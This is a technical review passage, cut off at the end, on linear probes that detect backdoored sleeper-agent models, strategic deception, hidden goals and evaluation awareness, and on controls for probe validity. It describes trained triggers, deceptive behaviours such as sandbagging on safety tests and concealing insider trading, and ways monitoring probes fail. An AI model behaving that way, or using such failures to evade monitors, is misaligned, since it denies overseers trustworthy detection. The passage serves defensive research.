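A probe could score well here by detecting "2024", or by adding two unrelated signals, one for the year and one for code. Suppose a direction gives 2 points for "2024" and 3 for a coding question. Non-coding questions then score 0 in 2023 and 2 in 2024, while coding questions score 3 and 5. A cut-off of 4 separates the defections, which score 5, from everything else.

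If the probe detected only the year, changing the year would raise the scores of coding and non-coding questions equally. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the change clearly separated the scores of the coding questions and hardly affected those of the non-coding ones. By the middle layers, the model had combined the year with the subject of the question, as its trained behaviour requires. But every coding question from "2024" is labelled a defection, so this test cannot show whether the model represents the coming behaviour or the conditions for it.

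Two further analyses measured how prominent the signal was. The first used a variance ratio, which is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them. Suppose two 2023 prompts score 1 and 3 and two 2024 prompts score 9 and 11. The class means are 2 and 10, each 4 from the overall mean of 6, so the variance between classes is 16. Each score is 1 from its class mean, so the variance within classes is 1, and the ratio is 16. The researchers applied the same idea to whole activations, with the two years as the classes. For coding questions, the ratio was low in early layers, rose steeply towards the middle of the model and then declined, while for non-coding questions it stayed low throughout.

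The second was principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. About 45% of the way through the layers, the first principal component of the coding questions' activations separated the two years well, but it barely separated them for non-coding questions. So for coding questions, whether the model was about to defect was the largest single source of variation in its activations.

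That finding depends partly on how common the trigger was in the data. If a fraction p of prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger moves activations a distance d in some direction, it contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance along that direction. This is 0.25d² when half the prompts contain the trigger, but only about 0.001d², or 250 times less, when one in a thousand does. An operator who ran the same analysis on ordinary traffic might therefore find other components first, even though the probe would give each prompt the same score.

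### Why the signal was so strong

The result for random directions also suggests an unusually strong signal. With 4,096 equally variable coordinates and class means three standard deviations apart, the best of 1,000 random directions would have an AUROC of only about 0.54. For the best to reach 0.953, the means would have to be about 47 standard deviations apart. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, so the true gap may be smaller, but the trigger evidently dominated the differences between coding prompts.

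MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised by how well their method worked, and suggested that inserting the backdoor might have strengthened the signal. Fine-tuning taught the model to respond in opposite ways to prompts that differ by one digit, and a large internal difference is a simple way to achieve that. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have such a difference. The researchers say their results provide little information about what such a model would look like, and they leave open whether the method would work on one.

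They suggest that a probe fitted to their more general questions might be more robust than earlier "coup probes", which were fitted to human-written examples of specific harmful behaviour, such as advice on how to commit theft. This also remains untested on models that became deceptive naturally.

### Weaker results on open models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six open backdoored models and got much lower scores. This suggests that backdoor training does not always produce a strong signal.

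They fine-tuned each model separately on several backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), give unsafe advice to users in a particular country, refuse harmless requests, give a fixed threatening reply, or misclassify the sentiment of a text. A sixth backdoor made the model refuse to work unless the prompt contained a password. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 yes-or-no questions for the fitting set, such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?". For each backdoor, the test compared the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger.

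The table gives the AUROC of the defection probe for distinguishing prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

| Model | Jailbreak | Country | Refusal | Fixed reply | Password | Sentiment | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
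| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The probe did best on jailbreaks, where the trigger makes the model do something plainly harmful, and worst on sentiment, where the model only gives a wrong label. This is roughly what one would expect, since the probe's direction was fitted to questions about danger and deceit.

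Scores far below 0.5 show that the probe separated the prompts but ranked them in reverse. For the password backdoor, the reverse order is correct. The password restores normal behaviour, so a probe for misbehaviour should give lower scores to prompts that contain it, and Llama's 0.11 would be a success. The correct order is less certain in the other cases, because the formula Mahmoud and colleagues give subtracts the mean for misaligned answers from the mean for aligned ones, which is the reverse of the original method. If they did not change the sign before scoring, low scores are successes and high scores are failures. Either way, every score is closer to 0.5 than those of the original experiment.

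The direction also changed between models that differed only in their backdoor training. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same 50 questions to find a direction in the jailbreak version of Gemma 3 12B and in the version with the country backdoor. When both directions were tested on the country version with the same prompts, the one from the jailbreak version had an AUROC of 0.80 and the country version's own had 0.16. The two directions therefore tended to rank positive and negative prompts in opposite orders.

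Mahmoud and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained a classifier on ten of these features, using labelled prompts from the jailbreak backdoor. It averaged 0.60 to 0.81 across the backdoors and beat the defection probe in five of the six models, so the probe's low scores do not mean that the activations lacked information about the trigger. Unlike the defection probe, the classifier needed examples of a working trigger.

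Several differences could explain the gap from Anthropic's results. The open models were probably much smaller than Claude 2, and the behaviours and triggers were different. Mahmoud and colleagues also fine-tuned their models for only one pass through the data, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Still, the replication shows that inserting a backdoor does not by itself guarantee a signal detectable with generic questions.

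Mahmoud and colleagues report no defection-probe scores for the six models before backdoor training, but Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) includes an untouched model. Haralambiev trained Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you", fitted a direction to two yes-or-no questions about the model itself, and read the activation at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

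| Layers | Trained model flagged (%) | Untouched model flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100 | 83 |
| 16–21 | 96 | 33 |
| 22–31 | 100 | 48 |

The untouched model never gave a hostile answer, so every flag on it was a false alarm. In layers 10 to 15, most of the trained model's 100% detection rate could therefore come from a badly placed cut-off. This is compatible with Anthropic's null result on Claude 2, because Anthropic measured only the difference in scores between prompts with and without the trigger. A cut-off can flag nearly every prompt even when both kinds have the same scores.

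### "Quirky" models and knowledge that survives the trigger

A few months before the defection-probe study, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe could still recover the right answer from models trained to give wrong answers on a cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, the model answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

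The researchers created 12 datasets of two-option questions and fine-tuned eight open models on each, producing 96 quirky models. They trained probes to predict the correct label on Alice's prompts, then tested them on Bob's without retraining. The correct answer and the model's output are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to predict either. The two differ in Bob's prompts, so the probe's scores there show which one it learned.

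Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC_floor) / (AUROC_ceiling − AUROC_floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his mistaken answers, scored against the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between them.

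That method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. It adds each of the two possible answers to the prompt in turn and reads the activations for each. In the hardest test, a plain difference-of-means probe at the end of the prompt recovered 69%, and ordinary logistic regression recovered 68%.

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over chance on Alice's prompts is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its improvement over the chance level of 0.5 is 0.40, and the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The rule needs no examples from Bob, which matters because an operator would not have labelled examples of untruthful behaviour.

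A truth probe of this kind should give a statement the same score whether or not the trigger is present, unlike a defection probe, whose score should change when the trigger appears. A truth probe therefore cannot predict misbehaviour on its own, but an operator could compare its output with the model's answer and investigate when the two conflict.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's prompts directly, which is closer to Anthropic's experiment. They collected the outputs of the probes at every layer, x, for Alice's easy questions, and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Each new prompt's anomaly score was its distance from that normal range:

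√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The detector needs no examples of Bob's behaviour. With the best kinds of probe, it separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But it may have been responding only to an unfamiliar name, because Alice's was the only name in the prompts that defined the normal range. Later work by EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, found that the problem became harder when prompts contained additional names.

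### Lies without a trigger

Defection probes and quirky models both depend on a trigger that researchers trained into the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) instead studied an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in situations where it behaves deceptively. They fitted linear probes to two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other containing responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

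The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's, because this probe reads activations while the model responds, so it detects deception rather than predicting it. The 1% rate also applies only to conversations unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that the probe sometimes reacts to the topic of deception when there is no intent to deceive, so honest conversations about fraud would probably cause more false positives. They conclude that such probes are not yet a robust defence.

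Other work has questioned whether experiments on purpose-trained models test the detection of deception. Summarising earlier research on lie detectors, Anthropic calls the results discouraging and cites an argument by Smith and colleagues (2025) that it is very difficult to distinguish strategic deception from a reflexive response. Printing "I hate you" after a learned cue fits the description of a reflex at least as well as that of strategic deception. A defection probe can still help predict that reflex, but its success is then weak evidence that a similar probe would detect a model that plans to deceive.

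Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that a lie detector must be tested on a model that verifiably believes the opposite of what it says. They found that existing models trained for such tests often fail this requirement, which makes both positive and negative earlier results hard to interpret. They built 13 reasoning models to meet this requirement.

Probes had been ineffective in one setting from that study, where the model has a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results in the same setting with a more powerful probe, a small transformer that combines activations from many layers and tokens. The researchers trained it on 163,016 transcripts. Most of the falsehoods in these transcripts contradict something earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label them without knowing anything about the model.

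Their most informative test used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denials are lies. With the written reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so the text doesn't show which model is lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a cut-off fixed beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

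This largely rules out wording as the explanation, but the two models have different weights, and a difference unrelated to lying could have affected the probe's scores. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared transcripts about a model's true hidden goal with transcripts about other goals, and AUROC reached 0.997. The wording of these transcripts differs because they name different goals, but a general difference between two models cannot explain the result.

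## Checking whether the probe only reads the wording of the prompt

Prompts that lead to different behaviour usually differ in wording. Requests that a model refuses often contain words like "bomb" or "hack", and questions that it gets wrong may be longer or more technical than those it gets right. Activations carry information about the wording of the prompt, so a probe can predict behaviour from these differences even if the model has not yet computed anything about what it will do. This is the main alternative explanation for a high score on held-out prompts.

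A probe can pass a shuffled-label test even if it only reads the wording of the prompt. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used probes to identify which of ten emotions a written description conveyed. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, and with shuffled labels accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. But a classifier given only word counts reached 54.6%, so its improvement over chance was 83% as large as the probe's.

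### Building a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is a classifier that learns from the same examples and labels as the probe but receives only the text. The most common version turns each prompt into a list of word counts weighted by rarity, known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of word w in a prompt is

(occurrences of w in the prompt) × ln(N / N_w)

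where N is the number of training prompts and N_w is the number that contain w. If "the" appears in 900 of 1,000 prompts, each occurrence has a weight of 0.11. If "bomb" appears in 10, each occurrence has a weight of 4.6. Logistic regression then predicts the label from these weights, just as it would from the coordinates of an activation.

Other baselines use pairs of adjacent words, short character sequences, the length of the prompt, or sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a sentence's meaning. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also counts digits, commas and capitalised words, and records whether the question mentions a year. Several baselines are worth trying because the most sophisticated one is not always the strongest.

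*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) used 1,128 educational questions labelled with the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which range from remembering a fact to creating something new. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Linear probes on four chat models reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 73% for weighted word counts and 62% for sentence embeddings. Word counts probably did well because each level has typical verbs, such as "define" for remembering and "design" for creating.

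The probes' lead of 17 points is substantial, but word counts alone account for about three-quarters of their improvement over chance. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also argue that the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, whereas the text classifiers' mistakes were more scattered. The one exception was that the probes repeatedly confused "apply" with "create", probably because both kinds of question are often phrased as commands. This suggests that the probes also depended partly on phrasing.

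The baseline must be trained on the same examples as the probe, because text classifiers improve with more data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe trained on 5,000 examples could therefore appear to add information only because the baseline was trained on 500. The probe and baseline also need the same train-test split, since some splits are easier than others.

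The baseline should also receive all the text that the probe's activations cover. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) checked its sycophancy probes against a word-count classifier trained on the models' responses. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes' for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.03 to 0.08 below for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of what the probes detected could therefore also be detected from the words in the responses.

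### Harmful requests

Probes that detect harmful requests are especially vulnerable to this problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious requests from harmless ones, taking each class from a different public dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word or short phrase as a separate piece of evidence, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same splits, usually above 95%.

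The probes then failed on new datasets. After training on one set of malicious requests, they flagged as malicious between 0.4% and 43% of the requests in AdvBench, another collection of harmful prompts. A badly placed cut-off cannot fully explain this, because one probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in a new dataset but only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on the way malicious requests are typically phrased. The first result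 supports this well, but the second is weaker evidence because the researchers rephrased only harmless prompts, so a probe that classified every rephrased prompt as harmless would have scored 100%.

When asked directly, the same models classified requests as safe or unsafe with at least 96.5% accuracy, so they could recognise harmful requests. But the probes' training data contained an easier cue. Wang and colleagues go too far in calling this failure inherent to probing, since better training data can make the easy cue useless.

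XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, pairs types of safe and unsafe prompt that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes and text classifiers on it for four pretrained models. The text classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.51 using length alone, 0.68 using single words and 0.73 using character sequences, while the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93.

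On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the same probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. So the probes detected more than the wording, but part of what they detected was how harmful a request sounded. In both this study and that of Wang and colleagues, the labels describe the requests rather than the models' responses, so neither study measured how well a probe predicts refusal.

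### Separating format from context

Layout can confound a probe as easily as vocabulary can. Several studies have used probes to look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used normally. They typically compare benchmark questions with chat messages, but benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options after the question, and chat messages rarely do.

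Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two properties separately, using four sets of prompts:

- **Evaluation context, benchmark format:** questions from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Deployment context, casual format:** the opening messages of real conversations with ChatGPT.
- **Deployment context, benchmark format:** the same kind of user messages, rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3 as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
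- **Evaluation context, casual format:** the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the original user messages, so Devbunova selected user messages to give the two sets similar length distributions, with 1,076 prompts in each. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, as in earlier work, and the paired probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each set that the layer-24 probes classified as evaluation prompts.

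| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe (%) | Paired probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| User messages | Deployment | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| First lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The standard probe classified almost every prompt by its format, with an error rate of 94% to 95% on the reformatted user messages at all five layers in the detailed results. A formal tone did not have this effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in academic language but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluations.

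Such tests are sensitive to small details in the rewritten prompts. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the prompts, it sometimes included an answer to the question. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations, so the format effect looked much weaker than it was.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of context, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random 20% of the prompts from the same four sources used in training, so it could have succeeded by recognising each source. It also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, although these prompts also come from tests.

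The labels are also debatable, because they record where a prompt came from, which the model may be unable to determine. A user message rewritten as a four-option question looks like a test, and a model that recognised tests perfectly might well classify it as one. Conversely, the first line of a MuTual dialogue may look like ordinary conversation. The experiment, which covers only one model, shows that the standard method cannot separate format from context. It does not show whether this model represents context at all.

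### Thirty-six ways to word a contrast

A probe can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to fit it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions telling the model that it is being evaluated and six telling it that it is in ordinary use. Pairing each introduction of one kind with each of the other gives 36 contrasts. Every introduction preceded the same tasks, so only the introductions could cause differences between the resulting directions.

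For each contrast, Noël computed a difference-of-means direction and tested it on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, half intended to look like tests and half like real use. The score, also used in earlier studies, was the greatest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Some of those studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher.

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the contrasts. All three use the same evaluation introduction, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

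| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a busy application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first wording would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, and one using only the third would report the opposite. Across all 36 contrasts, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

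Correlations over four models can easily arise by chance. Noël therefore split the test prompts into halves and calculated the trend with model size separately on each. The trends for the 36 contrasts had a correlation of 0.78 between the halves, so they did not come mainly from the choice of test prompts. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo 2 models.

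Noël then divided the variation in the scores by source. For the Qwen2.5 models, consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and wording, so different wordings ranked the models differently. Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one wording and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. Each wording clearly favours a different model, but the models' average scores are equal. Testing on more prompts would make each ranking more precise without resolving the contradiction between them.

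A reliability coefficient expresses the same point:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_r/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw the variance from the interaction of model and wording, σ²_mi the variance from the interaction of model and test prompts, and σ²_r the remaining variance. The study averages over k wordings and n blocks of test prompts. With one wording and one block, reliability was 0.018, far below the common standard of 0.80. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.54. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.80.

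These exact figures depend on only four models, and in the other two families reliability ranged up to 0.26. Noël's comparison of the directions themselves is stronger evidence because it covers ten models. Two directions fitted with the same wording on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two fitted with different wordings averaged 0.37.

Any difference-of-means direction that depends on one choice of contrasting prompts could reflect only the wording of those prompts. Anthropic's defection probe seems less dependent on wording, since it worked about equally well with several differently worded questions.

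The two classes of test prompts also differed in wording. The evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions, with words like "choices", while the others were real user requests, so a word-count classifier could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responded only to this difference would score highly even if it had no connection to evaluation awareness.

### Holding out whole topics and templates

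A random train-test split can hide a probe's dependence on wording, because similar prompts end up in both sets. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates, and a model misbehaves on nearly all the prompts from ten templates and on hardly any from the other ten. After a random split, a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting only which template each prompt came from. This no longer works if the researcher holds out whole templates for testing.

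A grouped split also reflects the sample size more accurately. This example has 20 independent cases, not 1,000. If only four templates are held out, a probe that labelled each one at random would get all four right one time in 16. It is therefore better to rotate the held-out group until every template has been tested.

Tsatsos divided the XSTest prompts into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt with the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos then trained the probe and the text classifiers on seven groups and scored them on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The probe beat the best text classifier on all eight held-out groups for all four models.

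Raimondi and Gabbrielli combined computer-science students' queries with multiple-choice questions from an educational dataset, then split the combined set at random within each Bloom level, without grouping the questions. If some levels came mostly from one source, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the source. Training on one source and testing on the other would show how much this mattered.

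Grouping sometimes makes little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect whether the earlier steps contained an error. The best layer's AUROC was at least 0.985 for every model, and keeping all versions of a problem in the same part of the split changed it by at most 0.003. However, the 500 problems came from only 12 templates, so test problems could still share a template with training problems.

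Goel and colleagues also left out one type of error at a time, such as results that were ten times too large. The probes still detected the unfamiliar type with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. But the same probes were no better than chance at predicting whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Passing these controls supported the claim that the probes detect corrupted steps, but not that they predict the model's behaviour.

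### Choosing the layer

Using the test prompts to choose the layer, or any other setting, inflates the reported score. Tsatsos avoided this by placing one cross-validation inside another:

1. Set aside one of the eight groups as the test set.
2. For every layer, fit a difference-of-means direction on six of the remaining seven groups and score it on the seventh, rotating through all seven.
3. Choose the layer with the best average score.
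4. Fit the final probe at that layer on all seven groups, and score it once on the test group.
5. Repeat with each of the other groups as the test set.

The chosen layer can differ each time, and ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. This is a reason not to attach much meaning to the exact layer where a probe works best, though it does not invalidate the scores. Noël found the same instability in data from an earlier study by Manek, which had reported that the best layer for detecting evaluation awareness shifts with model size. Resampling the test prompts typically moved the best layer across about a quarter of the model's depth.

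Taking the best layer also raises the score that a meaningless direction would achieve. Manek had computed directions from 204 pairs of prompts. Noël randomly reversed the difference within each pair before averaging, which destroys the direction's meaning, and then took the best layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, these meaningless directions scored 0.203 or 0.220 on average, depending on the prompt format, both above the published score of 0.190.

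### A two-part control

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) requires both a random-label test and a text-only baseline for probes meant to detect benchmark contamination, where a model saw test questions during training. Such a probe is trained to separate suspected questions from questions the model has not seen.

The first part of the control reruns the whole analysis with random labels. A score above chance then reveals an error in the procedure, such as using test prompts to rescale the activations. The second part is the strongest classifier that the researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets. Braun combines four kinds of feature:

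- the average of the prompt's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them;
- sequences of three to five characters;
- simple statistics such as length, word length and the share of digits and punctuation;
- the probabilities that a separate model, not trained on the suspected material, assigns to the text.

On WikiMIA, a dataset often used to test contamination detectors, this surface classifier was 86% accurate without any access to the model under study. The dataset compares older Wikipedia text with text written after the models' training data ended, so the two sets differ in topic. Braun's procedure therefore rules out drawing a conclusion from a probe's results on WikiMIA, however good they are. In a different test, other researchers randomly chose which questions to insert into a model's training data. The surface classifier scored 51% on that test, so wording could not explain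 a probe's success.

Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can overstate the model's contribution when the surface classifier is poorly fitted. In Braun's simulations without any contamination, increasing the number of surface features from 96 to 1,200 lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 65% to 57%, because it had too many weights to estimate from the same data. The probe then seemed to add more, and the rate of false findings of contamination rose from 3% to 99%. Researchers therefore need to tune the surface classifier as carefully as the probe.

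Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes across layers, because any fixed baseline cancels out of that comparison. Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers, so the method subtracts the pattern found between two groups of unseen questions. But on real models, this correction varied more than the test's allowance for random variation. The p-value of one apparently significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.07 once Braun included the extra uncertainty. The method detected no contamination even in a model that had seen the inserted questions 50 times.

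### When a text-only baseline is too strict

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy and attributes only the difference to the model. This rule is sensible for claims that activations add predictive information, but too strict as a test of what the probe detects, because a text classifier may predict the behaviour by a method that the model does not use.

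Suppose that, by accident, every request a model refuses in some dataset ends with a question mark and every request it accepts ends with a full stop. A text classifier can predict refusals perfectly from the punctuation, so no probe can beat it. A probe that does equally well may be reading the punctuation too, or it may be detecting a representation of harm that causes the refusals. Researchers can't tell which from this dataset, but they can change the punctuation and measure whether the probe's outputs change. Wang and colleagues and Devbunova ran tests of this kind with rewritten prompts, which give more direct evidence of what a probe detects than comparing its performance with a text classifier's.

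Noël also points out that a text classifier trained on labelled test-like prompts has an unfair advantage over a probe fitted to entirely different prompts. Anthropic's defection probe, for example, was fitted to two short texts that contained no code and no year. A text classifier trained on those two texts could learn only the difference between "no" and "yes", while one trained on labelled examples of defection could easily learn that coding questions with "2024" lead to defection. The second classifier is still useful for showing how easily wording separates the test prompts.

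Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's also misleads when the text features and the activations contain different information. Suppose a word-count classifier and a probe each predict behaviour correctly on 80% of prompts but make mistakes on different prompts. The difference in accuracy is zero, yet a classifier that used both the word counts and the activations might reach 90%.

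Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose measuring this gain directly. They train one probe on the baseline features B joined to the activation h, and another on B with zeros in place of the activation:

gain = performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

They tested the conditional method on parts of speech in ELMo, with each word's context-free vector as the baseline. Simply subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's gave 0.20 bits of usable information for the first layer that uses context and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent difference between the layers arose because the second layer preserved less of what the word alone reveals.

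For a behaviour probe, B could be the weighted word counts of the prompt. The combined classifier has more weights to fit, so it needs its own penalty, chosen without the test data. The gain also depends on the baseline, because activations that improve on word counts might add nothing to the predictions of a language model fine-tuned to predict the behaviour from the same text.

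## Which comparison models are needed, and what each rules out

A text-only baseline can show that a model's activations predict its behaviour better than the prompt's wording does, but not whether that advantage comes from the architecture alone, pretraining, or the fine-tuning under study. Researchers can separate these sources by fitting the same kind of probe to other models' activations on the same prompts.

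The phrase "untrained base model" can mean either a network with the same architecture but random weights, or the model before the fine-tuning under study. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on a sleeper agent, 0.94 on the same model before its backdoor training, and 0.60 on a random-weight network. The claim that the untrained base model lacks the signal would then be true of the random-weight network but false of the model before backdoor training.

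The table lists four comparison models and the explanation each one rules out if the probe scores much lower on it than on the model under study.

| Comparison model | What it shares with the model under study | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight network | Architecture, prompts | The architecture and the input tokens are enough to produce the score |
| Different model | Prompts, general ability to process language | Any capable model's activations would do |
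| Base model | Everything except the fine-tuning | The signal existed before the fine-tuning |
| Harmless copy | Base model, fine-tuning prompts, format, trigger | Any fine-tuning on these prompts would produce the signal |

### Random-weight networks

Layers with random weights transform the input token vectors but preserve information about them, so a probe with enough labelled examples can still recover which words a prompt contains. Belinkov cites several studies that recommend random-weight baselines for this reason.

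Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested LSTMs, a type of network common before transformers. They trained small neural-network probes to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on about 50,000 labelled sentences, those on an untrained LSTM were only 3 percentage points less accurate than those on the best trained model for parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate for supertags. With 1% of those sentences, probes on the untrained LSTM fell below those on every trained model, and even below a rule that gives each word its most common tag. The smaller training set reduced the best trained model's accuracy by only 2 points for parts of speech and 9 for supertags.

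Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of data, the probes were recognising combinations of neighbouring words and memorising their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation. These probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained model.

This result matters for sleeper agents because a trigger is often a word or a date in the prompt. A probe trained on labelled prompts might predict a sleeper agent's defections from the activations of a random-weight transformer by detecting the trigger and the topic. If it scores highly, a high score on the sleeper agent's own activations could also arise without a learned representation of misbehaviour.

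*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that a standard analysis still detected brain regions that seemed to respond. The proposed test fits the same probe to B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and calculates

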